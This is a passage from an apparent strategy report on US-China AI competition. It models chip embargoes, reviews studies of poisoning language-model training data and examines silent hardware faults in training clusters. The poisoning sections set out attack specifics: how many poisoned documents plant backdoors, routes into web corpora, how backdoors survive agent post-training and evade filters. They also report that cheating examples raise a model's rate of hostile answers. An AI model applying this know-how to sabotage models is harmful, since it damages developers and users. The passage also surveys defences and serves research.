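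*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year after a complete break in the chip trade with China. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion. Chinese producers would therefore gain only about 12% of what American firms lost, and American allies would gain most of the rest. But ITIF, which published the study and wants controls kept to a minimum, assumes that Washington would not use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. If it did, allied firms could not simply take over the sales, and China would suffer more.

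### Replacing compute with something else

A country that cannot find another supplier may still manage by using more of a different input. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. For compute K and research labour L, with compute given a weight γ between 0 and 1, output Y is

Y = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here σ describes how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is 0, the two work only in fixed proportions, as a processor and its memory do, so the scarcer one limits output. Epoch AI, for example, identifies high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the key bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1 − γ). Economists call the inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

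Suppose both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, and an embargo cuts compute by 90%, to 0.1. With an elasticity of 0.5, all three exponents equal −1. The sum in brackets is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so output falls to 1/5.5, or about 18% of its former level. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and for two changes in labour.

| Elasticity | Compute cut by 90% | Same cut, ten times the research labour | Same cut, where AI had done half the research labour |
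|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 32% | 100% | 23% |
| 2 | 43% | 302% | 28% |

If the elasticity is 1, hiring ten times as many researchers fully makes up for the lost chips. If it is 0.5, the same hiring raises output only from 18% to 20%, and no number of researchers could raise it above 20%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the corresponding limit when people are scarce. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, unlimited compute raises research capacity to L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). With an elasticity of 0.5, that is four times what people could do alone when AI handles half of the tasks, and 100 times when it handles 90%.

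The last column of the table shows a difficulty specific to AI. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so an embargo removes some of the labour that might have replaced the lost compute. If AI did all the research, compute and research labour would both fall by 90%, and output would fall to 10% of its original level whatever the elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data. A chip embargo affects all three uses of compute at once.

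### Two estimates that disagree

The evidence on which row of the table applies is poor. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over those years, so if compute replaces labour easily, the laboratories should have used much more compute per employee. To test this, Whitfill and Wu compared changes in compute per employee with changes in relative prices across 27 yearly observations. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes.

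Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the best current models. It measures compute by the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a constant. Because models grew so quickly, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages even as chips became cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

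Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had a reported ratio of research to training spending, one to three, only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every laboratory and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their staff counts also mix researchers with salespeople, and they had to guess some wages from job advertisements. The first estimate uses better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the model were correctly specified.

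Even in the pessimistic version, the target has some choice about how to absorb a loss of compute. Suppose a laboratory devotes 75 units of compute to training and 25 to research, and then loses 20 units. If it cuts both uses in proportion, its model gets smaller, but it can run as many experiments as before relative to the model's size, so its research keeps pace. If it trains a full-sized model instead, only 5 units remain for research and the number of experiments falls by 80%. An embargo therefore hurts most when the target tries to match its rival's scale.

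Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI could rapidly improve its own software on a fixed stock of chips, which is the recursion that worries Hendrycks and Khoja. In their model, the rate of improvement depends on φ, which measures how far past progress helps or hinders new discoveries, and on λ, which measures how much effort is wasted when many researchers work in parallel. If the elasticity σ is above 1, explosive improvement requires φ + λ > 1, which they think possible. If σ is below 1, it requires φ > 1, which they find fairly implausible because improvement would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. So σ also bears on whether denying a rival new chips could prevent a recursion or would only make it start with fewer machines.

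### Why no good is essential as such

The American economist Mancur Olson took a more optimistic view of shortages in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), a study of British food supplies in three wars. People call a good essential because they imagine having none of it. But a blockade usually removes only part of the supply, and users give up the least valuable uses first. The country loses the value of those uses, which may be small even when the good as a whole is vital. The country can also redirect labour and materials towards making more of the good or a substitute. Olson concluded that no good is essential in itself, a claim that can be tested against the history of wartime bombing.

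Cutting the least valuable uses of compute first limits the damage from a shortage, but it helps less as the shortage gets worse. In a simple illustration, if value falls in a straight line from the most valuable use to zero for the least valuable, losing 10% of compute removes only 1% of the total value. Losing half removes 25%, and losing 90% removes 81%.

A developer short of chips could drop free services and speculative experiments before cutting into its main training run. China's reported policy of saving H200s for training is an example of such rationing. Rationing helps less once the main training run uses most of a developer's compute, because few low-value uses are left to cut.

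Olson's argument also depends on conditions that may not hold in a sudden cut-off. Users need time to adapt, enough stock to last until they do, and products that engineers can redesign. Without these, the lack of one cheap part can stop production. The elasticity of substitution is then close to zero in the short run, even if it would be high after two years.

### Tracing a shock through the economy

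Economists use input-output tables to find which industries a chip shortage would reach. A table lists what each industry buys from every other for each dollar of its own output. Suppose a machinery maker buys 2 cents of chips and 10 cents of electronics for each dollar of output, and chips make up a fifth of the cost of the electronics. Each dollar of machinery then depends on 4 cents of chips, twice what the maker buys directly. If A is the table and d is final demand, total output x satisfies x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)^(−1)d. The inverse adds up the output needed from suppliers, their suppliers and so on.

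Brookings' *Hidden Exposure* (2023) used this method to show that American manufacturers rely on China far more than ordinary import figures suggest. Most tables group chips into a broad electronics sector, but the OECD study *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* used data that list semiconductors separately.

Daniel Carey of Epoch AI used input-output tables to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks (*China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*, October 2026). Carey modelled two scenarios, one in which both countries lose supply from Taiwan and one in which they decouple from each other. China assembles much of the world's electronics from imported chips, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

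Standard input-output analysis assumes that every industry keeps needing the same amount of chips per unit of output. This is the elasticity of zero from the earlier table, with no rationing by value, so the results suit the first weeks of a shock better than the third year. A ratio of 2.7 also does not show how large either country's loss would be. Because the tables cover cars, telephones and machinery as well as servers, a country could suffer badly by this measure even while its government reserved the remaining chips for AI.

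Bloomberg Economics made similar assumptions in estimating the cost of a war over Taiwan. In the 2024 version, published in The Columbian, output in chip-using industries falls in line with the supply of chips. Bloomberg's analysts identified replacement, workarounds and stocks as the main uncertainty. They estimated in 2026 that a war between the United States and China would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of its output (Insurance Journal, 2026). China would lose 11% of its gross domestic product, about 1.7 times the United States' proportional loss of 6.6%. These estimates include broader trade disruption as well as lost chips.

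The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* modelled trade in the materials that go into electronics and found that the United States generally depends more on its suppliers than China does on its own. The United States is especially exposed to exporters of processed materials, including China. These results are compatible with Epoch AI's, because China can be more vulnerable to losing chips while the United States is more vulnerable to losing the materials used to make them.

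### Ranking chokepoints

Governments cannot build a full economic model of every component, so some use scoring schemes. Sim and colleagues ask how exposed a country is, how much the technology matters, and whether the government can do anything about it. They divide each question into four indicators and score each from 1 to 5, where 5 is the highest risk. The indicators for exposure are the availability of substitutes, the time needed to replace the supply, the concentration of suppliers and the cost of switching. For replacement time, a technology scores 1 if a country could restore the capability within weeks, 3 if it would take six to twelve months, and 5 if it would take many years or might never succeed.

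By these descriptions, ASML's most advanced machines would score 5 for concentration, substitutes and time. Their score for political risk would be very different for Washington than for Beijing. The scheme scores concentration separately from the availability of substitutes, as Olson's argument requires, because a monopolist of something easily replaced has little power. The scores only rank risks, so a 4 is not twice as bad as a 2, and an average could hide the single indicator that matters. Sim and colleagues prefer expert judgement because they think precise numbers for things like tacit knowledge would mislead.

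Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the research firm Rhodium Group, compared China with a bloc of the United States and its partners. They judged China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They judged the bloc dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and applications, and slightly ahead in communications networks, and the two sides level in AI models. Their index, which measures market scale, share of supply and technological capability, helps show who leads at each stage. The Tony Blair Institute's scheme is more useful for judging whether a cut-off could be decisive, because it covers how long a replacement would take.

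### How the answer changes with time

The constant-elasticity formula treats the 90% loss of compute as immediate, but the loss from an export ban builds up over years. Suppose a country's compute would triple each year without a ban, and the ban blocks 90% of the additions. After one year, the country has 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had, falling to 20% after two years and 13% after three. Meanwhile, its engineers can redesign products and find substitutes, so the elasticity should rise. The table below assumes equal weights and unchanged labour, and ignores chips that wear out.

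| Years after the ban | Compute, relative to no ban | Output if elasticity stays at 0.5 | Output if elasticity rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 57% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 13% | 24% | 37% |

The ban does more damage each year if the elasticity is fixed, but if the elasticity rises over time, the loss levels off and begins to shrink in the third year. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a single elasticity, however well estimated, is not enough to determine whether an embargo would be decisive. The speed of adaptation matters as much, and none of the estimates above measures it.

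Some models do include time, such as Miao's (2024) model of the chip foundry industry, in which firms innovate step by step and trade may break down. In the model, the best subsidy for domestic factories is low when the risk of disruption is low, because the whole world benefits from better chips while one government pays. This helps explain why countries reach a crisis without alternatives. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* found that there were generally no good options for responding to a Chinese takeover of Taiwan, peaceful or contested, without earlier investment in factories elsewhere. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025), such vulnerabilities can take years to undo.

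## Experiments on contaminated training data

Economic models provide little information about contamination, and the evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments in which researchers train AI models on deliberately spoiled data and measure the results. An attacker could try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, or to make the whole model worse. Making the whole model worse takes far more bad data than planting a backdoor.

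### Backdoors from 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. That requirement would protect large models, because even a small percentage of a huge corpus is a lot of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers also called weights). They normally used about 20 tokens, or fragments of text, for each parameter, so the larger models were trained on far more text, but they trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the standard amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data.

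Souly and colleagues tried to plant a crude behaviour, writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success because the output was then visibly broken. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which gave them no extra protection.

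The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model.

Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text. An ordinary test would therefore miss the backdoor, but the backdoor also would not hinder the victim's ordinary use of the model.

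In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training on a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small specialised dataset), where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further training on clean data alone weakened the German backdoor slowly, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule.

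The experiments did not test whether the backdoors would survive post-training. They also did not include corpora as large as those used for frontier models. Large developers had reached 15 trillion tokens by 2024, 58 times the largest corpus in the study. The trend suggests that 250 documents might still be enough at that size, but this is an extrapolation.

### Bad data that lowers quality everywhere

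Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, ignored triggers and asked how much worse a model becomes at ordinary text as the share of bad data grows. They trained models with between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters on roughly 9 to 40 billion tokens, adding either gibberish or text that switched language. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design at the same point in training. If ε is the share of bad tokens, the proportional rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law:

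Δ ≈ Cε^a.

The exponent a measures how quickly the damage grows with the share of bad data. Doubling that share doubles the damage if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The fitted exponent was close to 1 early in training, then rose above 1 in the larger models and fell in the smaller ones. By the end of the planned training budget, both a and C were higher for larger models.

Textbook reasoning gives an exponent of 2, because a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where a small shift in any direction raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. Halder and colleagues proved that the exponent must be 2 if the training objective varies smoothly with the share of bad data and training reaches the minimum. They attribute the fractional exponents to real training stopping early. A model learns strong patterns quickly and weak ones slowly. Clean data barely constrains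 what the model learns about weak patterns, so a little bad data can change it a lot, and longer training reaches more of these patterns.

On this account, model size matters because small models also have a larger mismatch between what their training optimises and what the clean test measures. This mismatch dominates the damage and lowers the exponent. Larger models have less of a mismatch, so the slower effect of the weak patterns becomes visible and the exponent rises. Halder and colleagues propose this as a plausible mechanism and say that several of its assumptions still need testing.

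The formula does not imply that bigger models are always more fragile. A higher C means more damage at large shares, while a higher a makes the damage shrink faster as the share falls. The table uses invented values to show how the two interact.

| Share of bad data | Rise in perplexity, smaller model (C = 0.5, a = 1.0) | Rise in perplexity, larger model (C = 1.5, a = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
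| 1% | 0.50% | 0.38% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

With these values the larger model suffers more only when the bad share is above about 2.6%.

Governments can interpret a rise in perplexity more easily if it is expressed as a delay in development. Suppose ten times as much compute lowers the logarithm of perplexity by 0.2, a plausible round figure, and frontier compute triples each year, as in the earlier embargo example. The larger model in the table would then need 2.3 times the compute to make up for 10% bad data, which would put its developer about nine months behind. With 1% bad data, the developer would need 4% more compute and would fall two weeks behind.

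One percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus is 150 billion tokens, roughly the text of a million books and about 357,000 times the 420,000 tokens in the backdoor experiment. With documents of the same average length as in that experiment, the attacker would need about 89 million instead of 250. In this example, the attacker would gain two weeks.

Very small shares of bad data might do more harm than the power law suggests. In a simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, the exponent depends on how much clean data bears on each pattern. In one version, the exponent is 1 when clean data is plentiful and 0.5 when it is scarce. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the bad share by a factor of 100 cuts the damage only by a factor of 10. They think the law for real language models could change in this way at tiny shares, but their experiments used larger shares than most work on backdoors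 and don't show whether it does.

### When clean data makes the poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where diluting bad training data with good data, as a defender might, strengthened the bad data's effect. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one came from a user with the same name. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared, and never otherwise.

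Extra training time did not explain the result, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones produced at most 4% German. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the task and the name always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It ties German to the task, the more prominent of the two, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task without the German influence leave the name as the only explanation. In their simple statistical version of this idea, the fraction of the behaviour that passes to the model is

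L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn)).

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constant a (unrelated to the exponent above) represents the model's resistance to tying the behaviour to the task, and c represents its resistance to tying the behaviour to the name. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

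The effect also appeared with a more worrying behaviour. After fine-tuning on examples of cheating at simple tasks, the model gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time under the instructions used in those examples, compared with 4.3% for the original model. When cheating examples made up only a fifth of the training set and the rest were honest answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under normal instructions, the rate barely changed.

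A developer that buys data from several suppliers and tests each batch separately could therefore approve a batch that is harmful only in combination with the others. It is unclear how common this problem is. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and did not test pretraining. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, clean data had little effect on the poison, and in some earlier work it weakened the poison.

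### Getting into the corpus

A dormant backdoor doesn't impair the model that contains it, so it could slow a rival only if it were triggered in an important system, such as the agents that do AI research, or if its discovery forced the rival to retrain. Degrading a model's overall performance requires no trigger but takes far more poisoned data. Either attack could hold back a nation only if the attacker had access to the training data, the effect survived the rest of training, the developer failed to notice, and no clean copy of the model was available.

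Laboratory studies usually assume that the attacker can get text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to estimate how often an attacker could do this through comments that outsiders leave on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public crawl. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters of an open-source training pipeline. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, or about one attempt in 750.

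At that rate, an attacker would need nearly 200,000 attempts to place 250 documents, and more than 60 billion to place the 89 million in the degradation example. A well-resourced state could manage 200,000 attempts but could hardly manage 60 billion. The real odds may be worse for the attacker, since Graf and colleagues ran simulations instead of posting on live sites, many of which may block automated comments. The odds also depend on frontier developers' private filters, which may be stricter or looser than the open ones.

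Some developers use another model to rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, the kind of material used in the best-known backdoor result. But it kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims, which read like normal prose.

A state could also contaminate fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain this data from outside contractors, which an adversary could infiltrate. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than a web corpus, so general degradation would take less material, but people also check them more closely. American and Chinese developers both train on the open web, so text planted there could also contaminate models in the attacker's own country. An attacker could remove its documents from its own corpus, but could not protect its allies in the same way without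 telling them.

### Surviving the rest of training

Earlier studies had traced the effects of poisoned pretraining data through to finished chatbots. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did the same for agents that operate a computer. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, first by fine-tuning it on examples, then by training it on human preferences, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises tasks and learns from its successes.

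The backdoor survived all three. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent issued a planted harmful command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, the mid-sized agent on 51.9%, and the smallest on 13.1%. With the other trigger, even the largest agent reached only 10.5%. Counting one success in 32 tries as a successful attack favors the attacker, although a widely used agent might well encounter a trigger many times. The poison did not reduce ordinary ability: after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests and the clean model 58.3%.

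These strong results took many more poisoned documents than the 250-document experiments. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the backdoor appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single run with the weaker trigger. Their main experiments used 200 times that share, which would have been about 500,000 poisoned documents. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can give a frontier agent a reliable backdoor that lasts through post-training.

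Other results are less favourable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, with no trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the poisoned text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but clean fine-tuning reduced this effect to 2.6 points. In a model with 65 million parameters, the effect fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. Larger models lost more of the effect, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments they kept more of it.

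The two studies used models of mostly different sizes and planted very different behaviours. A general preference affects ordinary answers, so clean fine-tuning can correct it, whereas a triggered behaviour does not appear during clean training and therefore goes uncorrected. That would explain the difference in their results, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

Whether a backdoor survives later training probably also depends on what that training teaches. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Clean preference training, which taught the models to prefer harmless answers, then deactivated the backdoor. The same kind of preference training had almost no effect in Hu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because it dealt with harmful conversation and their backdoor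 concerned computer commands.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes earlier work with similarly mixed results. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of four planted behaviours lasted through post-training: producing useless output, favouring false beliefs and revealing hidden instructions. The fourth, complying with forbidden requests, did not persist as strongly. Safety training works directly against that behaviour, which fits the same explanation. Useless output persisted even with only 0.001% of the data poisoned.

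### Filtering and tracing the data

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) both found that harmful data can pass screening, including screening by another language model. An imperfect filter is still a good defence against general degradation, but a poor one against backdoors. If an attacker gets 2,500 documents into a corpus and a filter removes 90% of them, the remaining 250 are as many as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor. The filter would have to catch more than 96% to leave fewer than 100. The same 90% filter would reduce the share of bad data in a corpus from 1% to about 0.1%, which cuts the loss of quality at least tenfold if the exponent is at least 1.

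Looking for patterns across a whole corpus may work better than judging documents one at a time. Poisoned examples have to push a model in the same direction to have any effect, and their resemblance to one another can make them detectable. *TraceGuard* (2026) applied this idea to collections of images and captions. It suppressed various attacks across 19 configurations and kept more of the clean data than some competing methods. An attacker who knows about such a filter might adapt to it, and the filter can also discard material from an unpoisoned corpus.

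Developers can also check where data came from. Graf and colleagues recommend treating readers' comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Hu and colleagues also favour trusted sources, but neither group tested how well these checks protect a model. Developers using them would lose some useful text, because much of what people write online is anonymous. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what the system can do by running it in isolation, limiting its permissions, and having a person or a second program approve risky commands. These controls can stop a planted command even if nobody finds the documents the system learned it from.

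General degradation poses a different problem, because the developer may have nothing to compare the model with. Halder and colleagues could measure the damage only because they had also trained a version of each model on clean data. A frontier developer cannot afford to train everything twice. It usually predicts how a large model should perform from smaller ones, and if those were trained on the same contaminated corpus, the prediction already includes some of the damage. Training small models on separate parts of the corpus could reveal that one part is worse than the rest. These trials need little compute and are most likely to detect the large contaminations that would set a developer back by months. They are less suited to detecting the harm that Clarke and colleagues found, which appears only when datasets are combined.

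### Going back to a clean copy

Once a developer knows about bad data, the work needed to repair the model depends on when the data entered training. If the poison was only in the fine-tuning data, the developer can return to the pretrained model and repeat the later stages. When poison is scattered through the pretraining data, the only entirely clean copy is the untrained model.

Even then, the developer might not have to restart training from scratch. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly over a 90-day run, the copy saved on day 36 has been trained on about 100 of them, the number at which the attack by Souly and colleagues failed. If the developer could remove the rest, it could resume from that copy and lose 54 days. It could also continue training the finished model on clean data, which made the backdoor fade in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but it would have to know the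 trigger to check that the backdoor was gone. Neither repair has been tried on a frontier model.

The loss grows if the developer has already used the contaminated model to write training data for the next one. Clarke and colleagues cite research in which backdoors passed from one model to another through such data, though this generally requires both models to start from the same weights. A developer that keeps its original corpus, with the source and date of each document, can delete the suspect material and train again. Without those records, it may have to discard whole categories of data, including good material, because it cannot tell which documents did the harm.

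## Tests of faulty and tampered computing hardware

A model trained on clean data can still be damaged if the chips miscalculate. In each training step, thousands of processors work through different batches of text, and each computes how the weights should change. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy of the model, so a wrong number from one chip affects all of them. If the number is far enough off, training crashes and engineers investigate, but training may continue after a smaller error. Engineers call a wrong result that triggers no error message silent data corruption. Defects and wear cause it often enough that companies have measured it, and their measurements are the best available guide to what a saboteur could achieve.

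### How often chips fail silently

Data centre operators first reported silent data corruption in ordinary processors. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) drew on hundreds of thousands of machines and described a faulty processor that made rows disappear from a database. Google engineers described "mercurial cores", parts of a processor that nearly always calculate correctly but fail on particular instructions and numbers at a particular temperature. Google traced corrupted encryption keys and the deletion of live data to these cores, according to tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026). Meta (2025) later reported about one fault per thousand devices, far above the rate of errors from cosmic rays.

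At that rate, the 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs) on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model would have included about 16 faulty ones. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, note that Meta blamed such faults for six interruptions in 54 days of that training. In *Gemini* (2023), Google expected such faults to affect training every week or two.

ByteDance has since published more detailed figures in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers monitored 35 million GPU-hours of the company's training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three incidents caused a visible failure. The 18 incidents are equivalent to one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, or one every 19 hours on 100,000. The rate fell as ByteDance removed the faulty GPUs.

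### What the faults do to a finished model

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Healthy machines always gave exactly the same results, so any difference came from the fault. The errors altered the proposed weight changes by at most 5.1% in a single training step. During pretraining, the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy machine, but the loss (the measure of prediction error that engineers watch) stayed almost identical.

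They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on six question-answering tasks. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy machine's, and shuffling the training data differently changed the answers as much as the faults did. But on one task, where the healthy machine's model scored 91%, one faulty machine's model scored zero. Its loss had jumped too near the end of training to recover.

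Real faulty machines are scarce, so other researchers simulate them. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, took error patterns from a simulation of the H100's actual circuit design and reproduced them on one of 16 GPUs in 7,664 complete training runs. The models were small, with 124 million or 355 million parameters. For the smaller one, the outcome depended heavily on the format in which the chips stored numbers:

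| Number format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Finished, but perplexity changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16 bits) | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 (16 bits, wider range) | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Faults that struck in 1% of steps or fewer had no measurable effect on perplexity, and harm began at about 5%. Faults that began early in training did more damage. Some models with nearly normal perplexity still did worse on two language tests, so a developer that watches only the loss can miss harm.

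To weaken a model unnoticed, a saboteur needs the middle outcome in the table, which is the rarest. It almost disappears with 8-bit numbers, which developers now commonly use in training. However, a saboteur would choose the fault and might therefore do better than a random defect. The simulated errors may also be too mild. Tyagi and colleagues gave extra weight to single-bit errors, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), another detailed GPU simulation, found that these were a minority.

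An error's immediate effect on the loss is a poor guide to how long its damage lasts. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected errors into different parts of small models. Most caused a large jump in the loss that later training removed. Errors in the attention calculation, which determines which words bear on one another, barely moved the loss initially but caused the largest lasting change. They are an exception to the general rule that serious damage is noticeable. Doing the calculation twice can protect against these errors, and the paper's full set of protections slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

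### What the usual checks miss

Before putting new chips to work, operators run them under heavy load in a burn-in test. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that burn-in had caught only a quarter of the cases. Another 40% appeared about a year after installation. Lei and colleagues ran the chip vendor's diagnostic tests on eight machines that were known to be faulty but had passed earlier screening, and the tests caught two. One GPU got a particular calculation wrong about twice in a billion attempts. Another passed every test after a restart and failed again a month later. Burn-in also often misses chips that give correct answers too slowly, according to *GUARD*, and one slow chip can hold up the rest of a cluster.

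A tampered chip would be harder still to catch this way, because a test would have to include whatever triggers the fault.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let it repair one wrong bit and detect two. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) point out in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that it cannot catch mistakes made during calculation. Lei and colleagues found a single-bit memory error that error-correcting memory should have repaired but did not.

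Checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training, help only if the developer knows when the damage began, since every later copy contains it. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. Six showed sudden jumps in the loss, at different steps, and four ran normally. Engineers who see such behaviour usually suspect their own software first and can lose weeks looking for a bug.

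Finding a faulty GPU can take more compute than repeating the training it spoiled. For a fault that visibly disturbs one step in 1,000, Zheng and colleagues estimated that repeating the lost training takes 1.5% of the compute for a full run, while finding the GPU by older methods takes 29%. For a 90-day run, that is equivalent to 1.4 days and 26 days. If the fault shows in one step in 10,000, the search takes as much compute as nearly three complete runs. A saboteur could therefore do more harm by wasting engineers' time than by weakening the model, though better tools have removed much of this opportunity. Zheng and colleagues' system splits the cluster in two, repeats the original work on both halves and compares the results, which cut diagnosis from days to under an hour.

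Ma and colleagues concluded that repeating calculations may be the only reliable check. Repeating all of them would double the computation, so developers repeat only some. Google's system for *Gemini 2.5* (2025) repeated the 0.25% of training steps that looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption, or about one step in 6,700 overall. It usually identified the faulty chip within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs. ByteDance's system compares calculations that training already performs twice and repeats suspicious ones in idle moments. It slowed training by 0.86%, and other tests later found only one fault that it had missed.

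These comparisons work because accidental faults are erratic and differ from chip to chip. If somebody altered a whole batch in the same way, two chips could give the same wrong answer. A developer could use another make of chip as a reference, but different designs round numbers differently, which would hide small errors. Checksums, which test whether a result is arithmetically consistent, would still catch some of these faults. Ma and colleagues found checksums unreliable, but Lei and colleagues made them work by adding up the results before the chip rounded them.

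### Errors caused on purpose

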